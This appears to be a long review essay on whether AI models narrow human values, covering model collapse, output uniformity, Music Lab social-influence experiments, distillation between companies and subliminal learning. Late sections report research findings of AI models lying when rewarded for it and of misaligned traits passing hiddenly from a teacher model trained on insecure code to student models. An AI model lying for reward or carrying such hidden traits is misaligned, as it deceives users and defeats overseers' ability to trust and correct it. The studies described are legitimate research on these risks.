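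In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied how language changes under this kind of training. They ran two seven-billion-parameter models through ten generations, training each generation on 50,000 passages written by the previous one. Rare forms disappeared before common ones. The link between sentence structure and meaning became more regular for three generations and then broke down. This regularity lasted when the researchers kept the 70% of passages that scored best on tests of whether a reader could recover the content, but not when they kept a random 70%. Such a filter selects for clear writing regardless of the opinion expressed, so there is no reason to expect it to preserve a minority view.

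Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, came closer to values by measuring stereotypes. They trained a small model on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies from the opening words of the real ones, and they trained it on the results, repeating this for five rounds. After each round, they tested how well it identified a person's profession and compared the results for men and women. Their measure of the gap between the sexes rose from 13.2 to 15.8 after one round, while the model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. After five rounds, the gap was 19.4 and the knowledge score had fallen from 42 to 32.

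They conclude that bias can grow before the usual signs of collapse appear. The first-round results fit that conclusion, but the later pattern is less clear. In a version where the model wrote biographies from three examples, the gap rose to 18.8 after two rounds, then fell to 13.5 after five. A separate test of gender stereotypes showed no steady trend in either version.

### Measuring the values of successive models

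If training on model-written text were already narrowing values, newer models might represent human opinion less well than older ones. The evidence for this is weak. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), six models answered eight opinion questions in the roles of 640 imaginary citizens. Their answers were 23 to 31 percentage points away from those of the real population. On three of five American questions, 97% to 100% of the citizens played by GPT-6-sol, the newest OpenAI model in the comparison, gave the same answer, which is a severe loss of variety. But GPT-6-sol was 31 points away from the real population, and the much older GPT-4.1-mini was about as far away, at 30.

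*Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) compared three successive releases of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model with human survey data on 14 pairs of items. The first two releases matched the direction of the human result in 13 pairs, and the newest matched it in 10. The drop could be due to chance with so few pairs, and the middle release did best on the other measures.

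Models also resemble one another in the values they rank highest. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) tested eight models by having them choose repeatedly between values such as security, tradition and achievement. All eight ranked security and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) among their top three, and all ranked either hedonism or power last. Four put security first and four put universalism first. This agreement is hard to interpret without giving people the same test, since they may also rank power low.

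Minority opinions can also get lost when models summarise them. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two policy questions and asked participants whether most Americans would disagree with them. Every model's summaries represented the self-described minority less well than other participants. The study didn't test repeated training on model output, though such summaries could later become training data.

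### Are the models a hive mind?

The best-known claim of uniformity concerns models' answers in general, not just the values they express. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each language model to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. They measured how similar the answers were using software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests.

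That last comparison is a weak test, since any two relevant answers to one question will share a topic and vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs scored about 0.7, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

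Answers do cluster in one of the examples. When asked for a metaphor about time, models compared it to a river in 81% of the new answers and 90% of the original ones. People have used that metaphor since antiquity, and neither paper has a human sample to show whether models use it more often than people do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

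*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids both problems by counting one-word answers and using human data collected around 2004. Parikh gave 105 models prompts such as "Name a tree". Models said "oak" 95% of the time, while 31% of American students had named it first. The models were more uniform than the students in 18 of 20 categories. Across those categories, the most common answer accounted for an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'.

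Answers varied far more in categories without an obvious typical member. When asked to name a virtue, the models gave their most common answer, honesty, only 23% of the time, the lowest such figure among the 96 categories. A question about filial duty may be more like the virtue question than like a question about trees, though naming a virtue differs from recommending a course of action.

The census also doesn't clearly show whether models are becoming more alike. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional, but several recent Claude models became less so. When Parikh compared only models of similar size, the six main families showed no significant trend.

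### Narrowing within a single generation

A base model has learned only from a large body of text. The later stages of training, on example answers and on ratings or other rewards, can narrow its answers even if humans wrote all the text the base model learned from. Parikh tested models whose developers had published a copy after each stage. The table shows how often their answers matched the most common answer among the 105 models.

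| Stage | OLMo 3.1 32B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23% | 25% | 5% |
| After example answers | 54% | 37% | 22% |
| After preference training | 58% | 43% | 19% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57% | 42% | 18% |

Most of the change came from training on example answers. Part of it arose because base models often fail to answer a question properly, and they already ranked the common answer first among the leading candidates in 56–68% of categories. Other studies that Parikh cites used different measures and found that the main loss of variety occurred during preference training. Example answers can come from another company's model, and training on them then passes on that model's habits.

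Preference training can favour one answer even when people like several equally well. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with the scores of reward models, which predict human ratings during training. The scores matched the averages less closely where people disagreed and where answers were similar in quality. If a reward model scores one of two equally popular answers slightly higher, training will push the language model towards that answer.

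An extreme case helps separate the effect of preference training from that of recursion. Suppose that 40% of human-written text supports a view, and that preference training makes every model always give the majority answer. The view disappears from the models' answers in one generation. If models write 24% of the next training set, the view's share of that set falls only to about 30%, and it stays there as long as the proportions don't change. Later base models would still contain the view. So most of the narrowing that users could notice at present probably comes from what companies do after training the base model. Recursion would become the greater danger only if model-written text came to dominate the training data, or if people's own writing shifted to match it.

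Narrowing after the base stage is also easier to reverse. DeepSeek built two of the models in Parikh's census, v3-0324 and the newer v3.2, on the same base. In 35 of the 96 categories, v3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times, while v3.2 did so in only 7. Asking a model for variety is less effective. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, the number of different answers rose from 4 to 12, but 44% of the answers were durian.

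## Do experiments with people show chance deciding what becomes popular?

Researchers can't restart a society to see whether its values would turn out differently, but they can run a small artificial market several times from the same starting point. In the best-known attempt, described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a music website called Music Lab and ran eight separate copies of it.

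### Eight copies of one market

The site offered 48 songs by bands that almost nobody had heard of. The 14,341 participants, most of them young Americans, could click on a song to hear it, rate it from one to five stars, and then download it free.

The site sent a fifth of the visitors to an independent condition, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. It randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Each world started with zero downloads and kept its own count, and no visitor knew that the other worlds existed.

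The researchers ran the site in two versions. In the unranked version, with 7,149 participants, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, with the download counts beside them. In the ranked version, with 7,192 participants, they appeared in a single list, most downloaded first. The ranking strongly affected what people tried. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that visitors to the unranked worlds had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song and a 7% chance of listening to one of average popularity. In the ranked worlds, the figures were almost 50% and about 5%. The median visitor listened to only one song and downloaded none, so being at the top of the list was an advantage.

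### Inequality and unpredictability

The researchers measured a song's success by its share of all downloads in its world, which they called its market share. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same share and close to 1 if one song gets nearly all the downloads. With 48 songs, the average share is about 2.1%. The shares of two songs picked at random differ by an average of 2.1 percentage points if the Gini coefficient is 0.5, and by about 0.8 points if it is 0.2.

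The unpredictability of a song is the difference in its market share between two worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds. If a song wins 1% of downloads in one world, 2% in another and 4% in a third, the differences are 1, 3 and 2 points, so its unpredictability is 2 points. The researchers calculated this for each of the 48 songs, using all 28 pairs of worlds, and then averaged the results.

Two groups of visitors would differ a little even if nobody influenced anybody, because they contain different people. To allow for this, the researchers made the independent condition twice as large as each world, split it at random into halves, and compared the halves. They repeated the split and comparison 1,000 times. Social influence had an effect only if the worlds differed from one another by more than the halves did.

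| Gini coefficient | Unranked version | Ranked version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent condition | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Eight worlds with download counts | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Success was more unequal in every world than in the independent condition, and more unequal in every ranked world than in any unranked one. In both versions, success was also less predictable with download counts than without them, a statistically significant difference. Unpredictability was about 50% higher in the ranked version than in the unranked one, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* ≈ 0.06).

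Watts gives the example, repeated in Cornell Alumni Magazine's *its complicated*, of the song "Lockdown" by the band 52metro. It ranked 26th in the independent condition, but came first in one world and 40th in another. Its rank in each world seems to have depended on a few early downloads.

### How much the songs themselves mattered

However, chance did not decide everything. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent condition. They found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. This measure reflects what these visitors chose on their own more than it reflects merit.

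Averaging over the eight worlds removes most of the luck. Salganik and Watts computed each song's average rank across the worlds of each version, and the averages from the two versions had a correlation of 0.93. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, notes that one song was the most popular in seven of the ranked version's eight worlds. "Lockdown" is therefore an extreme case.

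Appeal was a poor guide to how large a success would be. Predicting songs' market shares in a ranked world from their shares in the independent condition gave only 16% less error than assuming that all songs would do equally well. Market share was hardest to predict for the most appealing songs, because they could become either modest successes or runaway hits. Rank was hardest to predict for songs of middling appeal.

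Salganik and Watts later repeated the ranked version with 2,930 participants, who were older and more international than before, in two worlds and an independent condition. Inequality was about the same, but different songs did well. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. Unpredictability seemed lower. In the worlds with download counts, the new participants listened to 7.2 songs each, up from 3.5, and Salganik and Watts suspect that this extra listening kept appealing songs from going unnoticed. If they are right, chance has less influence when people look at more of the options before choosing.

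### False popularity

Early leads in Music Lab came from real downloads. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested what a false lead would do, in an experiment with 12,207 participants. They let a market run for a while and then inverted the download counts in two worlds. The most popular song swapped counts and list positions with the least popular, the second most popular with the second least popular, and so on.

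For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. This did not happen for the market as a whole, partly because the very best songs regained their popularity.

Van de Rijt reanalysed the same data and came to a more sceptical conclusion. The inversion swapped the songs in 24 pairs, and in 20 of them it promoted the less appealing song. The promoted song's advantage shrank in each of these pairs before the experiment ended. The best song started at the bottom of the list, where visitors had to scroll to reach it. Among the later half of participants, it still received 75 downloads to the worst song's 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other. The two accounts are compatible, because a false ranking can bring a song extra downloads even as that song loses ground to a better one.

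### Do early leads last?

If early leads shrink, the differences between the Music Lab worlds might have been temporary. To check, van de Rijt split the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half and correlated the ranking in each half with the ranking in the independent condition. As a benchmark, he did the same with equal-sized samples from the independent condition, which show how high the correlation would be without social influence. The table gives the average correlation over the eight worlds of each version.

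| Correlation with the independent ranking | Earlier half | Later half |
|---|---|---|
| Unranked worlds | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Benchmark for unranked worlds | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Ranked worlds | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Benchmark for ranked worlds | 0.83 | 0.75 |

In the unranked version, the rankings in the worlds had almost matched the benchmark, so social influence seems only to have delayed the ranking that people would have produced independently. In the ranked version a gap remained, and in one of the eight worlds the match got worse. Van de Rijt concludes that the correction was nearly complete in both versions, but the ranked worlds seem too short to show whether it would have been completed there. He accepts that influence exaggerated the differences in popularity between songs, but disputes that it permanently changed their order.

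A false majority can sustain itself only if at least as large a majority of the people who come next are also wrong. In urn theory this condition is written *f*(*x*) ≥ *x*, where *x* is the share of people who have been wrong so far and *f*(*x*) is the share of the next people who will be. Van de Rijt found that older experiments did not meet this condition. In Solomon Asch's studies of the 1950s, participants judged which of three lines matched another after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. Only 37% gave the wrong answer, and the figure fell to 9% when one person disagreed with the others. In an experiment by Goeree and colleagues, participants guessed which of two urns a ball had come from after seeing everyone else's guesses. When about 90% of earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of the next ones were, and when 64% were wrong, 57% of the next ones were.

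Van de Rijt then ran an experiment long enough to observe the whole correction. He asked 5,068 people to choose between two options on seven questions, such as which wallpaper they preferred, which of two film stars they would vote for and which environmental measure was better. Without information about other people's choices, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular option. He showed other participants counts of earlier choices, rigged at the start so that about 93% seemed to have chosen the less popular option. The first hundred people to see the rigged counts chose it about half the time, and later participants chose it less and less. The false lead eventually disappeared on all seven questions.

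### When people don't see the alternative

Another condition in van de Rijt's experiment is especially relevant to AI. Participants saw the same rigged counts, but could choose only from the options chosen by two randomly picked earlier participants. If those two had chosen the same option, the computer recorded it as the new participant's choice.

Let *x* be the share of earlier choices that went to option A, and *p* the probability that someone who sees both options picks A. The next choice is then A with probability

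*x*² + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*p*.

The first term covers people who see only A, and the second covers people who see both. The expression exceeds *x* by (2*p* − 1)*x*(1 − *x*). If *p* is one half, the difference is zero and the process is a Pólya urn. If *p* is above one half, A's share tends to grow towards 100%.

On two of the seven questions, the election and the environmental measure, 54% and 55% of the people with a real choice picked the option that was less popular in the control condition. Its lead therefore grew, and van de Rijt counts these two cases as lock-in. On the other five questions, this share (*p*) was between 35% and 43%, so by his criterion the false lead would correct itself. But the correction would be very slow, because most people never get the chance to reject the leading option, A. With *p* = 0.4 and a starting share of 93%, about 92% of the next choices still go to A, and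 the number of participants has to grow about 400,000-fold before A loses its majority.

### Which party takes which side

Musical taste differs from moral or political opinion. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) used parallel worlds to study which American party adopts which position. They wrote 20 statements on issues "that might become future controversies", covering subjects such as cryptocurrencies, robot lawyers and genetic information. After pretests, they kept statements on which people had few settled opinions and the parties differed little.

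In one of their two experiments, the researchers divided 2,271 Democrats and Republicans among ten worlds and asked whether they agreed with each statement. In eight worlds, participants could see which party had so far been more likely to agree with a statement, in text colored blue for the Democrats or red for the Republicans. Participants in the other two worlds did not see this information.

Without social influence, the parties' rates of agreement differed by 8 to 10 percentage points on average, and the difference was not statistically significant on any single issue. With social influence, the average difference was 21 points among people who identified weakly with their party and 29 among those who identified strongly. For 13 of the statements, Democrats were the more supportive party in some worlds and Republicans in others. For example, Democrats supported a statement about students'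 character and Republicans opposed it in one world, while the parties took the opposite sides in four others.

The earliest participants had a lasting influence. The gap between the parties among the first ten people to answer a question correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who answered later, so it accounted for about 45% of the variation. The gap in the worlds without social information accounted for about 3%.

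Chance also decided which opinions went together. People who agreed with a statement on foreign tax policy were more likely to agree with seven other statements in some worlds, and less likely to agree with them in others. Across all pairs of statements, the correlations in one world explained on average only 3% of the variance in another. In a real country, people would probably think such a set of opinions expressed an underlying philosophy.

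The second experiment, in which participants tried to predict their own party's position, gave very similar results. But both experiments were designed to make influence strong. The questions began "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican", and the colours reminded people which side their party had taken. Participants also saw which party was ahead but not by how much, so a lead of one person looked the same as a large one.

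### Why some early leads survive

The experiments by Macy and colleagues seem to contradict van de Rijt's. Gelastopoulos and colleagues explain the difference with their theorem on lock-in, which compares how much an option's chances jump when it takes the lead against how much less appealing it is than the alternatives.

Van de Rijt's options differed in appeal by about 19 to 38 points. On four of the seven questions, the jump when an option took the lead was about 5 to 17 points, too small to overcome such differences. The statements used by Macy and colleagues had hardly any party lean to start with, so a modest jump was enough. In 19 of the 20 cases, the party less inclined to support a statement ended up supporting it more in at least one world.

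The researchers also reanalysed data from an experiment that ran 30 two-answer trivia questions in up to 15 worlds of 100 people each. Across all three data sets, the jump was larger than the difference in appeal for 29 questions, and the less appealing option finished ahead in at least one world for 28 of them. The same happened for only 5 of the 26 questions where the jump was smaller.

The fit is impressive, but the main analysis uses the same data to estimate the jumps and to test the theory. A check that used separate subsets for the two steps gave similar results, though with less data. Some of the worlds were also so short that a lead at the end might not have lasted, as Gelastopoulos and colleagues acknowledge.

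For values, the result suggests that early events matter most when people are nearly evenly divided and notice which side is ahead. An opinion that two thirds of people would reach on their own is hard to displace just by showing them that others disagree.

### Populations of language models

Researchers can repeat an experiment far more cheaply with language models than with people. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of model agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents each chose a name from the same list, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if they did not. Each agent had access only to its own recent rounds, not to the whole group's choices. The groups still settled on shared names.

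Some names won more often than others, even where agents tested individually had shown no preference. Small leanings can build up as copies of one model interact, so separate groups tend to reach the same result. A company that tested only a single copy might not find the leaning. The experiment also showed that a large enough committed minority could replace an established name.

People discussing filial duty lack one reason these agents had to agree. In the game, as with driving on the left or right, any choice works if everybody makes it. Families can look after their parents differently without causing problems for one another.

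### From songs to values

Music Lab downloads were free, and visitors could not take them back, but a download didn't commit them to anything else. A person's view of what children owe their parents may affect where she lives and whether she keeps her job, and it is often tied to religion and to how her own family behaved. Such ties usually make a value harder to change than a choice between unknown songs. This applies less to new questions, which people have not yet connected to much else. The results of Macy and colleagues suggest that these connections can form by chance, and a view that becomes a mark of party loyalty may then be hard to give up.

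The self-correction that van de Rijt found is less reassuring for values than for songs, because he asks whether the more appealing option ends up ahead, and with values the share of people who hold each one also matters. If 60% of people would support family care on their own and influence raises the figure to 85%, family care stays ahead, but the minority shrinks from 40% to 15%. That minority may be too small to win public services or to appear often in a model's training data. Salganik and colleagues found this kind of exaggeration in all 16 of their worlds.

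Chatbot users do not normally see how many other people accepted the same advice, so the pull of a visible majority is probably weaker for them than in these experiments. They do see the model's answer, which may leave options out. A chatbot that suggests only ways of making room at home for a frail mother resembles the condition in which van de Rijt's participants often saw a single option, where false leads grew or would have taken an extremely long time to fade. A chatbot that also describes paid care resembles the condition that showed both options, where every false lead disappeared. The analogy is loose, since a user can ask for alternatives or talk to her sister, but it suggests that a model's default answer influences users more by leaving options out than by giving the impression that most people agree with it.

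Another difference is that Salganik and colleagues kept the Music Lab worlds apart, which is partly why the worlds stayed distinct. They excluded data from anyone who had heard about a particular song from a friend, and they point out that any contact between worlds would have made them more alike. Countries exchange films, books and arguments all the time, so an accident in one country is less likely to make it lastingly different from its neighbours.

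An AI model that everyone uses is like having one Music Lab world instead of eight. Across eight worlds, luck partly cancels out, and the average ranking follows what people like. With only one, the 26th-best song might come first, and nobody could compare that result with another world where the song came 40th. Models from several companies would act as separate worlds only if each learned mainly from its own users, as each Music Lab world counted only its own downloads.

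## Did the early defaults of ChatGPT spread to other models?

Developers train models on the answers of other companies' models and on web text that includes conversations users have posted. Models can therefore influence one another, unlike the Music Lab worlds, which Salganik and colleagues kept separate. An early product could have set defaults for other companies' models this way. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is the best-documented candidate.

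### The character behind the defaults

Users soon learned to recognise ChatGPT's early manner. It often began by saying that it was an AI language model, and it denied having opinions or feelings. When it declined a request, it apologised and briefly explained why the request was inappropriate. On contested political questions, it usually listed arguments on both sides without choosing between them. A model with these defaults would give the woman with the frail mother reasons for family care and for paid care, then suggest that she talk to a doctor or social worker.

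ChatGPT's early manner was not inevitable, because a base model can continue a conversation in many voices and a developer has to specify the one it wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) recounts how Amanda Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 by placing fourteen sample conversations, in which an "Assistant" behaved helpfully, before the user's question. This made another helpful reply the most likely continuation. Companies later trained models on such dialogues and on human ratings. Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators* repeats the blogger nostalgebraist's description of the resulting ChatGPT as a language model simulating a character called the Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant.

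Those three adjectives leave most of a character unspecified. In *the void* (2025), nostalgebraist argues that models filled in the rest partly from what people had written about language models. In discussion of the essay, nostalgebraist added that people chose many of the assistant's notable qualities early on, "perhaps thoughtlessly", and that models improvised the others. Even the assistant's description of itself as an AI was a choice, though nostalgebraist thinks it was probably the right one.

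Any company offering a chatbot to millions of people would have worried about dangerous advice and accusations of political bias, so some caution would probably have been the default whichever company came first. The denial of feelings looks more accidental. Marks and colleagues list four ways to handle a model's expressions of emotion: train it to deny having emotions, train it to express whatever users like best, interfere as little as possible, or give it a stock answer that the matter is uncertain. They think it is unclear which is best.

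### Copying answers and judgements

In the original form of distillation, the student model learns to match the probability the teacher model gives to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to a model seldom reveal all these probabilities, so other developers usually train on the text of its answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as common practice among developers of smaller models with public weights. Large companies also do it internally, training a big model they never release and using it to improve the ones they sell.

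*When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two well-known cases from 2023, Alpaca and Vicuna. Stanford researchers made Alpaca by training Meta's LLaMA model on 52,000 instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model closely related to ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers trained LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT and shared online. A model trained on such conversations also learns to write the disclaimers and refusals they contain.

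Developers copied models' judgements as well as their answers. UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023, contains GPT-4's scores for about 250,000 answers, and Hugging Face used it to train its Zephyr model. A model trained this way learns which answers GPT-4 rates highly, even if GPT-4 wrote none of them. Because GPT-4 replaces the human raters, the new model can pick up GPT-4's leanings without its wording.

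A model's style is much easier to copy than its ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Human raters judged these models competitive with ChatGPT. On more targeted tests, the imitations closed little or none of the gap between the original models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the imitation data covered heavily.

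A more recent pair of models shows the same pattern in programming. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a smaller model trained on Claude's recorded attempts to solve programming problems. The smaller model used every kind of action that Claude used, but relied more heavily on the most common ones, so the entropy of its actions was 0.41 bits lower. There is only thin evidence for the paper's suggestion that copying Claude's procedure could improve success, since successful runs shared 20.4% of Claude's tool signatures and failed runs shared 19.3%.

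### Learning from descriptions of ChatGPT

Web text can pass on ChatGPT's defaults even if nobody sets out to copy them. Many pages contain its answers, so a base model learns that such wording tends to follow a question. Many others describe ChatGPT, including news reports, jokes about its apologies and complaints about its refusals. A model can learn from these what an AI assistant is like.

Marks and colleagues call their account of this process the persona selection model. On this account, a model learning to predict text learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and chatbots. Later training gives the model evidence about which character the Assistant is. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a model on many statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model replied in German, although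 it had seen no examples of such replies. In another, adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the text used in the first training stage made the finished assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of badly behaved AI made it behave worse.

Suppose early text in a base model's training data makes a hedging assistant in ChatGPT's manner nine times as probable as a blunt one. If each later training example fits the blunt character twice as well as the hedging one, four examples change the odds from 9 to 1 for hedging to 16 to 9 for bluntness. But an example to which both characters would respond identically leaves the odds unchanged. Real training doesn't update probabilities so neatly, but the calculation suggests that later training can easily override early text on the subjects it covers, while early text keeps its influence over the subjects it misses. One such subject may be who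 should nurse an elderly parent, which few companies probably train their models on at length.

The persona selection model also gives a reason to doubt that ChatGPT mattered so much. Marks and colleagues cite research that found the Assistant at one end of an axis in models' internal representations of characters, close to helpful, professional human types. The same axis already existed in the base models. Companies that want a helpful product may therefore end up with a persona like a polite consultant because human writing contains so many such characters. But if those base models were trained on a lot of text by or about chatbots, ChatGPT may have helped shape that end of the axis.

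### Models that give another model's name

For a while after ChatGPT's release, almost any model trained as an assistant was liable to say that OpenAI had made it. Such mistakes also have causes other than copying, though researchers have treated them as a sign of it. In 2024, Li and colleagues found identity confusion in 7 of 27 models. After comparing the models' outputs, they attributed the confusion to hallucination (producing plausible falsehoods) rather than copying.

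A sweep in March 2026 asked 102 models short questions such as "What is your name?" in English and Chinese. More than a third named a different model at least once. A later sweep covered 190 models and eight languages, with 320 answers from each model. About 60% gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. ChatGPT and Claude were the most common wrong names. The Kimi K2 models, from the Chinese company Moonshot, almost always named Claude when they gave a wrong name.

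A model calling itself by another model's name is poor evidence of distillation on its own. Asked in Chinese, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in response to one question and DeepSeek in response to another. It seems more likely that Chinese web text associates AI assistants with those names than that Anthropic trained Claude to imitate DeepSeek. A model that gives its own name may still have been distilled, because a developer can replace "Claude" with its own model's name throughout the training data. The answers can also change within days. On 17 July 2026, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 called itself Claude in four of ten replies, but three days later it always gave the right name.

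### Kimi and Claude at work

The choices a model makes are harder to disguise than its name. In early 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. Yang and colleagues looked for signs of such copying in how 18 models from eight companies handled customer service tasks, such as exchanging an item or cancelling a flight.

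The researchers separated the steps that every successful model took from those that only some took. Cancelling a flight, for example, requires a call to the cancellation tool, but looking up the booking first is optional. Two models agree on an optional tool if both use it or both skip it. The researchers combined this agreement with measures of the order in which models use tools and of how they reuse the results. Another language model separately scored the similarity of the models' wording from 1 to 5. The table compares several models with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

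| Model | Agreement on optional tools | Overall similarity in tool use | Similarity in wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81.0% | 83.0% | 3.85 |
| Kimi-K2 (thinking) | 82.6% | 82.7% | 3.65 |
| GLM-4.6 | 80.4% | 80.3% | 3.42 |
| Kimi-K2 | 70.2% | 77.9% | 3.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.9% | 79.5% | 3.15 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 76.1% | 2.70 |

The thinking version of Kimi-K2, which reasons at length before acting, was closer to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its choice of optional tools than Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 was, and almost as close overall. Kimi was less similar to GPT-5 than to Claude, so the tasks alone don't explain the similarity.

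Yang and colleagues also tested whether their measure responds to copying by training a Qwen model on 200 of Claude's recorded tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek R1, which it was not trained on, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. Copying can therefore produce the pattern seen in Kimi. But every model in the study scored between 71% and 85% overall, and the two versions of Kimi-K2 differed by nearly five points. On optional tools, the Kimi-K2 version without long reasoning was further from Claude than GPT-4.1 was. Kimi's likeness to Claude is suggestive, but it concerns checking and phrasing in customer service, which are weak evidence about moral or political views.

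### Calling a model Claude

In another test, from July 2026, researchers checked whether models had picked up Claude's character along with its name. They added a single line, such as "You are Claude", to the instructions of seven models and looked for changes in behaviour. If a model had learned Claude as a separate character, the line should have made it act like that character.

The line had a large effect on GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu. In test scenarios, the real Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced 88% of its answers with a phrase like "I want to be direct with you". GPT-5.2 never did, while GLM did in 12% of answers under its own name and 42% when it was called Claude. When called Claude, GLM also began using "I appreciate" in 61% of answers, compared with 1% for the real Claude. GLM seems to have learned a caricature of Claude, which could easily have come from descriptions and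 samples on the web.

GLM's behaviour also changed under Claude's name. On subjects that the Chinese government restricts, such as Tiananmen, the share of uncensored answers rose from 17% to 85%. But telling GLM that its developer was a Western company had a similar effect, with 62–81% of answers uncensored. In scenarios that promised a reward for lying, GLM lied in 63–69% of cases with no instructions and in 22% under Claude's name. Any assistant's name reduced the figure to 20–40%, and an instruction containing only the date reduced it to 43%. So GLM became more honest because it was treated as an assistant in use, and Claude's name had no measurable additional effect.

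Kimi K3 almost never lied, whatever name it was given, and calling it Claude hardly changed its wording. On a personality questionnaire, it was statistically indistinguishable from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on seven of eight traits. This doesn't settle whether it inherited those traits from Claude, because GLM matched Claude almost as well and GPT-5.2 also behaved like Claude on the honesty tests. Several companies appear to have arrived at the same general type of well-behaved assistant, whether or not they copied one another.

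### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also pick up a trait that the teacher's text never mentions, an effect called subliminal learning. Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated it in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). They instructed a copy of GPT-4.1 nano to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers. They then trained a fresh copy on the lists. The fresh copy named the owl more than 60% of the time when asked for its favourite animal, up from 12% before this training.

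Harmful traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. The researchers trained a model to write insecure code, which also made it express hostile views. They then had it solve school mathematics problems and kept only the correct solutions that showed no sign of hostility. A student trained on these solutions gave misaligned answers to about 8% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

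This can happen when the teacher and the student start with the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Let *d* be the small change in weights that gives the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* describes how outputs respond to changes in the weights. If the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output by minimising squared error, its weights first move in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between this direction and *d* is |*Jd*|², which can't be negative. A student that imitates the teacher's lists of numbers therefore moves, at least slightly, towards the weights that made the teacher favour owls. If the two models start with different weights, the change *d* need not give the student the same trait, so the argument fails.

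In experiments by Cloud and colleagues, student models reliably learned traits from teacher models with the same starting weights. When the student and teacher were different models, the trait passed only between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share starting weights. Subliminal learning therefore can't explain how ChatGPT's habits could reach models that other companies built from scratch. It could matter when a company trains one version of its own model on the output of another, or when many developers start from the same public model.

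The robustness of the effect is still disputed. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed it for Qwen and, more weakly, for Google's Gemma. The effect persisted when they replaced lists of numbers with chess moves, but the European model Ministral showed almost no effect. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that traits can pass through faithful paraphrases of ordinary sentences, raising a preference by up to 19 percentage points, even when the sentences express the opposite preference.

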